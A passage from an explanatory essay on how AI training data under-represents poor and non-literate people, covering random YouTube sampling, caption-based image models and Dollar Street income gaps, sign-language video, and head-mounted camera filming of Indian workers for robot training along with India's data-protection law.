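YouTube does not publish how many videos it holds in each language, and its search favours popular ones. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) sampled videos by guessing addresses at random, which gives an unwatched video the same chance of selection as a famous one. Each address ends in 11 characters, with about 18.4 quintillion possible combinations. If YouTube held a billion videos, only one guess in 18.4 billion would find one, according to *How big is YouTube?*, a post by a member of the team. The team made the search about 32,000 times as efficient with shortcuts, such as using YouTube's search, which ignores capital letters, to check many addresses in one query. They estimated that YouTube held about 10 billion public videos, so with these shortcuts roughly one guess in 57,500 would find a video. After several months they had more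 than 10,000 videos.

An older method is much faster, and the team found that it gave similar results. YouTube's search can find an address from the characters before a hyphen, so a query for a few random characters returns up to 20 videos. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman used this method to collect 246,381 videos for *One Platform, Four Languages* (2025), which compares those in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. The median video in each language had between 34 and 39 views. In the first sample, sixteen videos accounted for more than half of all views, and only 13 per cent of videos had more than 1,000 views, according to the project's summary, *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023).

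The same summary estimates that 32 per cent of videos with a detectable language are in English, 10.5 per cent in Hindi, 8 per cent in Spanish and just over 6 per cent in Arabic. Collections that researchers assemble in other ways can have a very different mix. *MM-Soc* (2024) describes one with nearly 2 million YouTube videos. Only 16 per cent of them have a stated language, and English accounts for 85.3 per cent of those. Uploaders who state a language may not be typical, but a model trained on such a collection would probably learn from a much higher share of English videos than YouTube as a whole contains.

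Random samples are of little use for studying small languages. If one video in 100,000 were in Zarma, YouTube would hold about 150,000 of them, but a sample of 246,381 videos would include only two or three. OpenAI's Whisper, which the team used to detect languages, would also mislabel those few, because Zarma is not among the roughly one hundred languages it can identify.

### Filming and being filmed

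Hindi videos have a median length of 29 seconds, against 98 to 148 seconds in the other three languages, and people uploaded more than half of them in 2023. McGrady and colleagues attribute much of this to India's ban on TikTok in 2020, after which many of its users seem to have moved to YouTube. Hindi videos with few views also receive more likes than similar videos in the other languages. The researchers suspect that many people use YouTube as others use WhatsApp, to chat lightly within a small group. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) reports early results from a follow-up study that also point to more videos for friends and family.

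This is the most encouraging evidence that people who write little may be making public video, because a 29-second clip requires almost no typing. But the evidence is indirect, since the researchers have no information on uploaders' schooling, and graduates can also share short clips with family. To find out, someone would have to ask a sample of uploaders whether they can read, or ask non-literate people whether they upload videos.

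Voice messages are probably easier for someone who cannot write, but they mostly travel through private and often encrypted apps, so they rarely reach the public web. The farmer's most natural recorded speech might be a message to her sister on the nephew's phone, and it should stay private unless she decides otherwise.

Many more people appear in videos than upload them. A nephew who films a farmer at a wedding chooses what to show, but as a relative he may let her talk. An aid agency's film crew may choose two sentences about hunger from an hour's interview. Digital Green, which began as a research project in India, trains local people to film farmers demonstrating a technique, then shows the films to other farmers nearby. The farmers in these films don't hold the camera, but they explain their own work to people who can judge it. YouTube's data doesn't capture these differences because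 it identifies the account and not the person filmed.

Ordinary uploads can still record things that a film crew would omit. In *Quotidian Web*, Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) call the platforms that host them "accidental archives" of daily life and compare them with the ruins of Pompeii. The first random sample included lectures, homework, and barely audible three-second clips of ceremonies. Almost 30 per cent of the hand-checked videos were about video games, so the archive covers some parts of daily life far better than others.

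Zheng and colleagues found that uploaders often did not seem to want a broad audience, so they publish only statistics and share full samples only with researchers who promise not to identify anyone. A company that downloads the same videos to train a model makes no such promise. YouTube lets uploaders choose whether outside companies may train on their videos, but this setting does not restrict Google, which owns YouTube. The setting also gives the farmer no choice, because the account belongs to her nephew. YouTube increasingly blocks automated downloading, which Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to AI companies. The blocking gives uploaders some protection from outsiders, but also makes it harder for independent researchers to check who appears on the site.

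### How a caption teaches a picture

A widely used kind of image model learns from photographs paired with text. It turns each photograph into a vector x and each text into a vector y, both of length 1, and compares them. In SigLIP, a Google design, training reduces this quantity for every pairing of an image and a text in a batch:

loss = log [ 1 + exp( −z × (t × x·y − b) ) ]

Here x·y measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and t and b are numbers adjusted during training. The value of z is 1 if the text came with the image and −1 if it came with a different image. Training therefore moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from those of other texts.

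The text paired with an image usually comes from the web page where the image appears. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) used page titles and alt-text, the short description that web authors attach to an image for people who cannot see it, for its very large collection. If an agency publishes a photograph of the farmer choosing seed from a gourd under the title "Drought leaves Niger's women hungry", a model trained on it learns to associate her with drought and hunger. Her neighbours might have written that she is keeping back the early millet. That could also be true, and it would have taught the model something about seed, but her neighbours have no website where they could publish it.

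Models can also learn unintended associations from captions. Wang and colleagues tested whether their models matched random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled objects, more closely to "male" or "female". The closer match was "male" about 85 per cent of the time, and using ten times more training pairs did not reduce this.

### The gap between rich and poor homes

Dollar Street, a project of the Swedish foundation Gapminder, shows how families on different incomes live. Its creators began by photographing 264 homes in 54 countries, according to *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024). The version in *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) has 38,479 photographs from 63 countries, and families' incomes range from about 27 to 19,671 dollars a month. The income figure is an estimate of what a family consumes, based on its own answers and adjusted for its size and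 for local prices:

monthly figure = yearly consumption ÷ 12 ÷ number of adult equivalents

The usual scale counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3, so two adults with three children count as 2.4 adults. If they consume 2,880 dollars' worth of goods a year, their monthly figure is 100 dollars per adult.

To test a model, researchers match 96 of the collection's 289 topics with ImageNet categories such as "stove". The model compares a photograph's vector with the vector for each category name and picks the closest. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained a SigLIP model on English captions and tested it this way in *No Filter*. It named 62.4 per cent of items correctly in homes with incomes above 1,998 dollars a month, but only 29.9 per cent in homes with 200 dollars or less.

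A model with such a gap would serve the farmer badly if she photographed a broken tool and asked what to do. Closing the gap would improve her representation as a user, but it would be little evidence that she is represented as a source. To pass the test, a model only has to label three stones around a fire as a stove. It doesn't need information about who may light the fire or what people discuss beside it. Dollar Street also includes photographs of families' "most loved item" and "things I wish I had". These come closer to showing what a family values, but they have no obvious ImageNet category.

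### More pictures, and the filters that remove them

Developers often keep only pictures with English captions. Pouget and colleagues measured the effect by training one model on 10 billion examples with English captions and another on 10 billion from the whole web, with foreign captions translated into English. The whole-web model narrowed the income gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points and recognised 49.5 per cent of landmarks worldwide, compared with 43.8 per cent for the English model, which mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto. Both models were trained only on English text, so the gain came from a wider range of pictures and descriptions.

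The worldwide model scored slightly lower on ImageNet than the English-only model, at 68.2 against 70.4 per cent. Developers judged models mainly by tests of this kind, which helps explain why English-only training became common. But a model that Pouget and colleagues trained on worldwide data and then briefly on English data matched the English-only model on ImageNet and still recognised more landmarks. In a test with pictures and concepts chosen by native speakers, worldwide data improved results for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili.

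Wang and colleagues then tested whether more data alone helps. They trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, with almost no filtering and the same amount of computing for each model. The table shows what their largest model gained when the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs.

| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet | 74.4% | 75.1% |
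| Matching photographs to captions (COCO) | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Naming objects in Dollar Street | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Telling where a Dollar Street photograph was taken | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Income gap in Dollar Street | 33.0 points | 32.1 points |

With more training data, scores on the standard tests barely changed, while scores on the cultural tests improved by a statistically significant amount. A larger collection includes more pictures of things that are rare on the web, so a model has a better chance of learning them. The biggest gain was in guessing where a photograph was taken, which a model can do from wall paint or roof tiles without knowing what the objects in the picture are for. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data narrowed the accuracy gap between income groups, but their Dollar Street figures are nearly flat, and the gap grew slightly for one of the three model sizes. Describing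 the results as an improvement in "cultural diversity" makes them sound much stronger for poor households than they are.

Despite its size, the collection is also unbalanced by language. English accounts for 35 per cent of its 100 billion pairs and Māori for 0.001 per cent, or about a million. Wang and colleagues raised Māori and six other languages to 1 per cent each during training. This improved results in those languages as a group and slightly worsened them in the larger languages, but it required repeating the same Māori pairs many times.

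Developers also filter pictures for quality, because many captions on the web have nothing to do with the picture. A common filter uses CLIP, an earlier model from OpenAI, to calculate how closely each picture's vector matches its caption's, and discards pairs below a threshold. But CLIP may also give a low score to an accurate caption if its subject was rare in the training data. If the nephew posts a photograph of the family granary with its Zarma name, the filter may discard it. A model trained on the remaining pairs is then even less able to match granaries to their names, and if developers use it as the next filter, it discards even more of these pairs.

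Wang and colleagues trained models on three equally large sets of pictures: one filtered with CLIP, one filtered with a model trained on their own multilingual data, and an unfiltered English sample. Models trained on the CLIP-filtered set did best on standard tests, but both filters lowered results on cultural tests. The multilingual filter did not prevent this, presumably because a thing can be rare in any language. Developers could instead set a separate threshold for each region or language, or ask local people to check a sample of what the filter rejects.

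### Tests by region

Dollar Street mostly tests whether models can name objects. Newer tests cover what a picture means to people in a particular place. *CulturalVQA* (2024), by Nayak and colleagues, uses questions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions in 11 countries. The best models of the time did well on North America and much worse on African countries. *All Languages Matter* (2025), by Vayani and colleagues, tested 16 models on picture questions written in 100 languages. GPT-4o, the strongest of them, was far less accurate in Amharic than in English.

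Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, so the gaps may be smaller now. Both tests use questions with short written answers that a reviewer can mark as right or wrong. Even a high score can therefore show that a model knows which dish people serve at a funeral, but not whether it understands a family's argument about the cost.

### Signed languages

Deaf people who sign can be represented in these systems only through video. Signed languages have their own grammars, and none has a written form that most signers use. The World Federation of the Deaf counts more than 70 million deaf people, most of them in developing countries, and more than 300 signed languages. Many deaf children in poor countries never attend a school where anyone signs, so they may grow up unable to read or to follow speech.

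The available video comes mainly from three sources:

- **Television:** The BBC-Oxford collection has about 1,400 hours of British Sign Language, all from interpreters who appear in the corner of BBC programmes. The signing is fluent, but the content is whatever the BBC broadcast.
- **YouTube:** *YouTube-ASL* (2023), by Uthus, Tanzer and Georg at Google, gathered about 1,000 hours of captioned American Sign Language from more than 2,500 signers. A successor has over 3,000 hours in more than 25 signed languages. Many of these signers talk about subjects of their own choosing.
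- **Volunteers:** For *ASL Citizen* (2023), Desai and colleagues asked 52 people to film themselves making individual signs. The signers agreed to this use, but a list of signs contains no conversation.

The interpreters resemble the Bible readers in Meta's speech collection, since both express somebody else's words in their own language. A model trained on interpreters could learn to serve deaf people without learning anything from what deaf people say themselves. YouTube is better in this respect, but it favours large signed languages whose users have phones, data and the ability to add captions. If the farmer had a deaf cousin who had never been to school and used signs that only her family understood, no public collection would be likely to contain those signs, and nobody would have written captions to teach a model what they mean.

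Consent is also harder to handle for sign language video than for speech. Software can disguise a voice without changing the words, but blurring a signer's face removes part of the sentence, because signers use their faces for grammar. In American Sign Language, for example, raised eyebrows can turn a statement into a question. People who posted signed videos for other deaf people did not necessarily agree to train translation software. Google published links to the YouTube videos instead of copies, so later users can't get a video once its owner deletes it, but models already trained on it don't change.

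In *Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale* (2024), Rust and colleagues at Meta blurred the faces in a large collection of signed video to protect privacy. They trained a model on this video without captions by having it fill in hidden parts, then trained it further on a smaller, translated collection recorded in a studio. Blurring reduced accuracy somewhat, but the results show that developers could use public video to teach a model movement and video of consenting signers to teach it facial expressions. The final stage still needed English sentences because the aim was translation.

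### Video without captions

Some researchers think that models should learn mainly by predicting video. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that people learn how the world works largely by watching it, and that text contains only a small part of this knowledge. Learning from video could help represent the farmer, because no agency would have to describe her. A model trained this way could also use a three-second clip of a ceremony, which is useless to a model that learns from captions.

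Assran and colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a leading example released in 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video. It predicts a vector that summarises the hidden part of a clip, rather than the picture itself. It can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf, and represent what is predictable, such as where a hand is going. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, the model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects it had not seen before.

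Even without captions, developers still choose the videos. Assran and colleagues selected many of their YouTube clips for similarity to existing collections of human actions. This could leave out unfamiliar work for much the same reason that CLIP rejects unfamiliar captions. They also connected the model to a language model to answer questions, so the words in its answers, and much of the knowledge behind them, came from text.

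A model could learn a good deal about customs by predicting video. If guests in hundreds of clips remove their shoes at the door, or younger people greet elders with both hands, the model would learn to predict it. It could also learn practical skills that people find hard to put into words, such as how deep a heel presses a seed hole. Companies that want to teach robots such skills now commission first-person video of people at work. The strongest argument for video is that written collections contain little of this knowledge.

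However, a custom is more than a regular pattern of behavior. People in a village may all carry water in yellow cans because the shop sells no others, and all avoid a certain tree because an ancestor lies beneath it. A model that predicts movement would treat the two alike. Prohibitions are especially hard to learn, because when everyone obeys one, the video shows nothing happening. A model can distinguish a prohibition from a habit only if someone breaks it on camera and others react. People seldom upload such moments, and a random clip of a few seconds would often miss the reaction.

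*VideoNorms* (Varimalla and colleagues, 2025), one of the few tests of this ability, has video models judge whether people in American and Chinese television scenes are following or breaking a social norm. The models were worse at recognising violations than compliance, and worse on Chinese scenes than on American ones. They were also worse at citing gestures and expressions as evidence than at citing words. These models were trained on language as well as video, so the test does not show what a purely predictive model would do. But television drama is an easy case, because actors make their disapproval obvious.

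Reasons are even harder to learn from video. Video could show that the farmer waits after the first rain while her neighbour sows at once, but not that she waits because her aunt lost a harvest, unless somebody said so. To learn from the sound as well, a model would need to understand spoken Zarma, and existing speech models have gained most of their understanding of spoken language from text. A model may therefore learn what people do by predicting uncaptioned video, but it would still need their explanations to learn why.

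## Head-mounted cameras on Indian workers

Web video rarely shows a task as the person doing it sees it, with the hands and the object close to the camera. A robot's camera will have roughly that view, so robot developers want egocentric video, usually shot with a camera worn on the head. For years it came mainly from universities. The best-known academic collection, described in *Ego4D* (Grauman and colleagues, 2022), has 3,670 hours of daily life filmed by 931 people in nine countries, including India, Rwanda and Colombia. Facebook and a group of universities recruited people who agreed to wear the cameras. The universities put the filming through ethics review, and the team blurred faces where necessary.

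The Indian Express cites an estimate by Stellaris Venture Partners, an investment firm, that robotics laboratories will need 100 million to 1 billion hours of footage in the next two to three years. Even the lower figure is about 27,000 times the size of Ego4D. Companies have turned to India for much of this footage, and during 2026 reporters found them filming in garment factories, a barber's shop and kitchens. Manual workers, who write little of the text used to train language models, are being recorded in large numbers, though mostly for their hand movements and sometimes without their agreement.

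### From a clip to a robot's movement

Chatbot developers could start with the text already on the web, but nobody had compiled a comparable collection of recordings of skilled movement. An operator can steer a robot by remote control while it records its own motions, or do a job while holding a copy of the robot's gripper. Both methods work well but are slow and expensive. Training robots in simulation is cheap, but simulators still model the weight and flexibility of real objects poorly. Filming people at their ordinary work costs less than remote control and captures real cloth, clutter and interruptions.

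The Indian Express reports that before developers can use the raw footage, reviewers go through it frame by frame and mark where the hands and objects are, where the fingers grip, and when contact begins and ends. They also divide the work into named micro-actions, so that a clip of someone assembling a device becomes "pick screw", "align panel", "tighten fastener" and "place finished unit". Developers use the labelled clips to train vision-language-action models, which take in a camera picture and a written instruction and produce a movement.

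In the simplest kind of training, called imitation learning, the model sees a frame and the instruction, predicts the next movement, and is corrected by the size of its error:

loss = average of (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

The video shows a human hand and contains no commands for a robot's motors, so software has to estimate the position of the wrist and fingers in each frame and convert their path into one that a gripper can follow. If a tailor slides a sleeve three centimetres to the left and the model predicts two, training adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Her reason for moving the sleeve affects training only if it changes how she moves.

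Video misses even some of the physical skill. Ashish Narayan, a machine technician in Nagpur, loosens his grip when he frees a jammed loom so that he doesn't break the thread. Video shows where his fingers are but not how hard they press. Some collectors add motion sensors, but these also record movement rather than pressure, so a robot may have to learn the right pressure by trial and error.

### Two garment factories near Delhi

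In early April 2026, a video of Indian garment workers sewing with white camera bands around their heads spread on social media. A widely shared post, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Training Their Own Replacements*, claimed that the workers were preparing the machines that would take their jobs. India's oldest trade union objected that using workers to build automation tools adds to the exploitation they already face, according to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026). The early coverage did not establish where the workers were or who had supplied the cameras.

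Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* (2026) traced workers wearing head-mounted cameras in May to a factory in Gurugram, outside Delhi, owned by the clothing exporter Pearl Global Industries. The news site openDemocracy later interviewed 20 workers there and at Pearl Apparel, a smaller, unconnected company, for an investigation that The Wire republished as *Told to Train AI Models, Indian Workers Fought Back*. The cameras came from Egolab.AI, which two teenagers had founded in January. The American start-up Build AI bought Egolab in March. It had already put 100,000 hours of first-person video online for anyone to download, 27 times as much as the Ego4D dataset contains.

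The workers heard several explanations, none of which mentioned robots. At Pearl Global, the visitors who handed out the cameras said they wanted to know what people did during their shifts and for how long. One worker doubted this because the factory already had cameras. At Pearl Apparel, staff said that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, or that the film would be used to train other workers. A personnel manager there admitted that senior management had not told the personnel office the purpose either. A young tailor and his friends opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips that showed their hands and their work and included everything they had said. Many of them had already guessed that the filming was for AI.

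They each got a carton of mango drink for this. Accounts of their ordinary pay differ. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that they earned 20,000 to 30,000 rupees a month for 12-hour shifts. A tailor there told openDemocracy that he had earned about 15,100 rupees a month for eight-hour shifts, and 18,500 after a wave of strikes in April.

Egolab promised factory owners in a brochure that workers would opt in voluntarily and could withdraw at any time. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent, verbally or in writing. Arnav Kabra, then Egolab's head of business operations, replied that the company had obtained consent "in our own way", but did not explain further and stopped answering calls. Neither Pearl company answered the reporters' questions.

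Workers' attempts to stop wearing the cameras are better evidence than either statement. One woman took hers off because it made her head hurt, and her supervisor repeatedly told her to put it back on. The devices heated up near the wearers' temples, and one worker disliked being unable to speak to a spouse without being recorded. Some workers switched the cameras off, or removed them to go to the toilet and did not put them back on. A manager at Pearl Apparel told openDemocracy that no worker had worn the camera for a full eight hours.

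The filming stopped at both factories after about two weeks, and neither the factories nor Egolab has explained why. The Wire presents this as successful resistance, and the missing hours must have made the footage less useful, but the strikes were about wages.

### Who talked to whom near camera 02

Egolab offered factory owners a free "labour efficiency report" in return for access to their workers. A sample report showed workers idle for an average of 2.2 hours a day, at a cost of about 33,000 rupees in lost output. It listed a "best worker" and a "worst worker" based on the time each had spent working, and showed that people from other stations had gathered near the wearer of camera 02 between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m. The sample was a sales document, and its figures may not come from a real factory. But the company could have produced such a report at Pearl Global, because the camera team wrote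 down each device's serial number next to the wearer's factory number.

This is a crude measure of work. A slow tailor who never pauses would score higher than a fast one who finishes early and rests, and two people discussing a puckered collar might be counted as socialising. How the footage is used also matters for consent, because someone who doesn't mind teaching a robot to sew may object strongly to giving her supervisor a record of her conversations.

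Robot training does not require this link. A collector could give each device a random number, keep no list of who wore it, and refuse to show the footage to the factory. The collector would then have to offer the factory owner something else, probably money.

### Nagpur, Karur and the Guardian's six factories

Outside the Delhi area, hundreds of people at the textile factory in Nagpur also wore recording devices throughout their shifts, except at lunch and in the bathroom. Narayan told The Indian Express that managers had described this as a way to "improve operations". They did not tell him which company would receive the videos. He expects to lose his job eventually because of them, and compared the experience to making his own coffin.

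In June the Guardian reported on six factories in five Indian states. According to IBTimes UK's *This Is a Dystopian Nightmare* (2026), the factories received money for allowing the recordings, but the filmed workers got no extra pay. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* adds that many of the workers did not know the data could be sold to companies developing automation.

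NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a similar scene in October at Texworth, a textile factory in Karur, Tamil Nadu. Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, was packing aprons and had to wear a camera for the third time. She learned its purpose from the NPR reporter. She has worked there for ten years, earns 90 dollars a month and says this is the only job she knows how to do, so she could hardly risk losing it by refusing.

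Karur is also the Indian base of Objectways, a data company with offices in the United States, which films in textile factories and sells labelled footage to robot developers. Its head, Ravi Shankar, told the Indian Express that people who make videos for the company earn 250 to 350 rupees an hour. He did not make clear whether factory staff get this money. If they do, it would be a large sum for them. Based on a nine-hour day and a six-day week, Kirubakaran's wage is about 37 rupees an hour, roughly a seventh of the lowest rate Shankar gave.

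### People who film themselves for a fee

Elsewhere, people sign up for the filming and value the money. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes men and women across the country who film their own housework. One of them, Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai, straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes for Objectways. If her hands leave the picture, the app blares "hands not detected". The Straits Times' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* reports that she asked the news agency AFP who else would pay her 250 rupees an hour for housework.

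In August Bloomberg described a waste sorter named Rathore, who films her hands as she separates plastic. Business Today's *In India, workers supplement their income by filming daily tasks* reports that she earns about 20,000 rupees a month from sorting and 150 more for each hour she films. Forty hours of filming a month would raise her income by almost a third. She is saving for her four children's education and does not know exactly what the footage is for.

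Mohammed Ashim, a barber in Bengaluru, films five or six hours of haircuts and shaves a day, according to the BBC. He likes the money but told the BBC he was more excited to be doing something so futuristic, a remark that Realtid's *De bär kameror på huvudet för att träna AI* repeats in Swedish. Mohammed Arman, a garment worker, told the BBC that the extra income was important to his family. Rashdan Technologies, one of the companies that buy such recordings, said it put consent first and avoided giving customers identifying details.

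Rates vary widely. The table converts them at 95 rupees to the dollar.

| Person filmed or company paying | Payment for an hour of footage |
|---|---|
| Staff at the six factories in the Guardian's report | nothing extra |
| People filming for Rashdan | $0.50 to $1.25 |
| Rathore, sorting waste | $1.60 |
| People filming for Objectways | $2.60 to $3.70 |

Robot laboratories probably pay much more for the finished product. An estimate quoted by Scroll puts their spending at $1.5 billion to $50 billion for 100 million to 1 billion hours. If the two low figures go together and the two high figures go together, that is $15 to $50 an hour. The difference has to cover equipment, labelling, rejected clips and profit, so it does not show that anyone is being cheated, but it does suggest room to pay people more, especially in the factories that pay them nothing.

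These workers are in a much stronger position than Kirubakaran because they can stop without losing their main job. If a poor person isn't free to refuse 250 rupees an hour, she isn't free to accept any other job either, and banning the filming would only take the income away. Better information and steadier terms would help more than a ban. Market vendors in Bengaluru who wear cameras for the staffing company Instawork have complained of shifting pay (Kava and Sigamany, 2026, *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*).

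### What a model can learn about the workers

Most of the Pearl Global workers Scroll met came from villages in Bihar and West Bengal. They were Muslims, Dalits (people from castes once treated as untouchable) or members of other disadvantaged castes. The video therefore shows people whom collections of writing probably represent badly. However, Scroll did not report how many could read, and the tailors who watched the clips on their phones were not cut off from digital technology, as the millet farmer in Niger was.

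Footage of a job also does not always show the people who normally do it. Objectways has furnished a floor in Karur as a fake apartment, where a 21-year-old engineering graduate folds a towel on nearly every part of a bed. She makes about 90 four-minute clips a day, or six hours of footage. A model trained on her clips might learn to fold towels very well without learning anything about a domestic worker's day, such as which room the employer wants done first or what happens if the worker is late.

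Processing then removes most of what the workers say. Egolab says it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. The tailors could hear themselves on the memory cards because those recordings had not yet been processed. Muting protects the workers, and Egolab should do it if they never agreed to be heard. But it also deletes their jokes, complaints and advice to each other, which appear in the sample efficiency report only as idle time. Rathore switches off her camera when somebody calls to her. Ashim's camera blurs his customers' faces, so a model can track the razor but can't detect whether the customer is pleased.

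The remaining data contains real knowledge, because no manual describes everything a good tailor does when the cloth slips. A robot trained on her movements would learn something directly from her. In this narrow respect she is represented as a source of knowledge, unlike the Bible readers in Meta's speech data.

The model learns much less about her aims. It could infer from enough clips that she wants the two edges of a seam to meet, because she keeps correcting the cloth until they do. It could not infer whether she thinks the piece rate is fair, what she would teach an apprentice first, or whether she wants a robot to learn her job. A reviewer writes the task description, and the customer decides what the robot should do with it.

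One worker told Scroll that a machine might manage a shirt but that a coat takes real skill. Another told openDemocracy that if robots could sew, the factory owners would chase the poor away. Language models still depend on other people's writing for what these workers think. Both remarks are available to models only because journalists interviewed the men and published what they said in English.

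Collectors could change this fairly cheaply for people who want to take part. They could pay an experienced tailor to explain in her own language how she sews a difficult garment as she films the work, and keep her explanation with the video. In Ego4D, by contrast, hired annotators described what each camera wearer was doing. Robot developers might also find the explanations useful, because they need models that connect words with actions. The same method would suit the farmer in Niger, whose commentary could give the reasons that silent video leaves out.

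### Cheap labour, population and customers' kitchens

Companies seeking a representative picture of human work would film in each country roughly in proportion to its population. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so it would still be a major source, and its prominence alone does not show that companies film there because wages are low. NPR cites India's large population, relatively low wages and openness to new technology as reasons. The Indian Express puts more weight on cheap labour and weak protection for workers.

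The other countries where the companies collect help to separate these explanations. Objectways collects in India, the United States, Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines. Humyn Labs, a Bengaluru company, has committed 20 million dollars to collecting in India, Southeast Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and Realtid reports having about 96,000 collectors in Latin America and Southeast Asia. None of the three lists a country in sub-Saharan Africa, which suggests that low wages alone do not determine where companies film, since wages are also low in countries such as Niger.

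Objectways pays Americans to film housework, although they cost far more than Indian workers, because its American customers want robots that can work in American homes. Many Indian families eat from steel plates, which survive a hard grip and a fall, and a robot trained only on those might smash a ceramic plate. Humyn's co-founder Manish Agarwal told the Indian Express that film from people's own homes may have limited value because demand depends on where customers plan to put their robots.

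The pattern is consistent with companies looking for the cheapest workers who do the tasks a customer wants done, in surroundings like the customer's. Garment factories suit this because workers are cheap, sewing a seam is much the same in Gurugram as in Guatemala, and one manager can give access to hundreds of workers. Farmers are also cheap, but their tasks and surroundings don't match what customers want. Demand may spread to some rural jobs, because Shankar says his Indian clients want robots to tap rubber trees, dust solar panels and remove the stems from chillies, where workers are hard to find, the sites are remote or the work is gruelling. Farm tasks that nobody would pay to automate will probably remain unfilmed.

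### What Indian law requires, and from when

India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 and issued the detailed rules in November 2025. The Act requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and given by a clear action. The company must explain what data it wants and why, in a notice available in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. The Act makes no special provision for people who cannot read the notice. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If the workers' accounts are right, the filming at the two Pearl factories would have failed nearly all of these requirements.

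But the Act's main duties, including those on consent, take effect only in mid-2027, as The Wire notes. So far the government has brought into force mainly the parts that set up a Data Protection Board. Egolab's claim in its brochure that it complied with the Act therefore gave the workers little protection in April, because they could not yet enforce the consent rules. An older rule requires written consent for sensitive data, including biometrics. But it defines biometrics as measurements used to verify identity, which would probably exclude ordinary film of someone sewing.

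When the consent rules do apply, the Act will let employers use staff data without consent for the purposes of employment or to protect themselves from loss. A factory owner could argue that this covers a productivity report. Selling film to a robot company is much harder to justify as a purpose of employment, but the wording is broad and a court may have to decide.

Companies may also argue that the Act does not cover the footage. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru, told Scroll that film of anonymous hands falls outside the usual idea of personal data. *Why Pronto's physical AI training pilot is drawing scrutiny* (2026), an article on the law firm Trilegal's website, notes that genuinely anonymised data may be outside the Act and that India has no separate law for it. This argument is plausible for a blurred, silent clip in a finished collection. It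 is weak for the original recording at Pearl Global, when the camera picked up voices and a list linked the footage to a particular worker, and for any footage a company uses to rank named workers.

According to the accounting firm EY (2025), the Act also exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics if it meets standards in the rules. The exemption does not apply if somebody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person, which should exclude any footage that is also used to rank staff. It is uncertain whether training a commercial robot counts as research.

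The Act has no separate rule for bystanders on video. An identifiable colleague or customer has the same rights as the person wearing the camera, so in principle the company needs a legal basis for recording each of them. The Act exempts individuals who film for personal or domestic purposes, but that would probably not cover someone who sells Objectways an hour of video from her kitchen, even if the only bystander is a relative. Blurring faces helps, but it happens after the bystander has been recorded.

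Kapoor suggests that workers need collective rights over such data, because its use affects all of them even if no single worker's data matters. This resembles the CARE principle that a community should control how others use its data. Garment workers have no collective owner like the five Māori tribes that own Te Hiku Media, but a union or an elected works committee could negotiate over who may film, who sees the footage and how much each worker is paid. Each worker would still need the right to refuse, since a committee might accept terms she objects to.

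### The IT ministry and Pronto

The only official response in these reports concerns cameras in private homes. Pronto, a Bengaluru company that sends domestic workers to customers at short notice, had been testing cameras on some of these workers. *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI* (2026), by the digital-rights group SFLC.in, describes outward-facing cameras that recorded people washing dishes, folding laundry and preparing meals. After the news came out in May, Pronto said the test reached only 0.1 per cent of its customers and required their consent. It also called the programme opt-in and lawful, according to Business Today's *Pronto defends AI camera pilot after privacy backlash* (2026).

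That reply leaves out the domestic worker who wears the camera. The Human Rights Research Center observes that Pronto's privacy terms all concern the customer and hardly mention her. A customer can decline the filming and choose another cleaner, but the worker may fear that the company will send her fewer jobs if she declines.

Business Standard (2026) cites a report that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was looking into Pronto's filming. OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026) instead says that the ministry was investigating Human Archive, an American start-up that puts cameras on Indian gig workers. That summary was generated by AI, but one of the news stories it lists also connects a privacy investigation with Human Archive, so the ministry may be looking at both companies. None of these reports mentions a finding, a penalty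 or an inquiry into the garment factories.

### No sign yet of replacement

No report has shown that a robot replaced any of the filmed workers. IBTimes UK reviewed the year's coverage in late October and reached the same conclusion. The fear of replacement is still reasonable, and even Shankar calls it "a real concern". But collecting footage is an early step, and robots still handle cloth badly.

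The cost of robots also protects Indian workers from replacement for now. NPR mentions a household robot that sells for 20,000 dollars, which would pay Kirubakaran's wages for more than 18 years. A factory robot might work longer hours than she does, but it would need maintenance and reliable electricity. Objectways uses large generators to help power its own buildings in Karur. Kapoor and Shankar both expect people to remain cheaper than robots in India.

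However, Indian wages may be the wrong comparison. Many of the developers buying this footage are abroad, where labour costs far more, and the factories being filmed sew for foreign brands. If a robot in the United States could make and pack aprons at a competitive price, the customer could move its orders there, and Kirubakaran could lose her job even if Karur never had any robots. To detect that, researchers would have to track export orders as well as robot sales in India.

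## Phone records and satellite images in Togo

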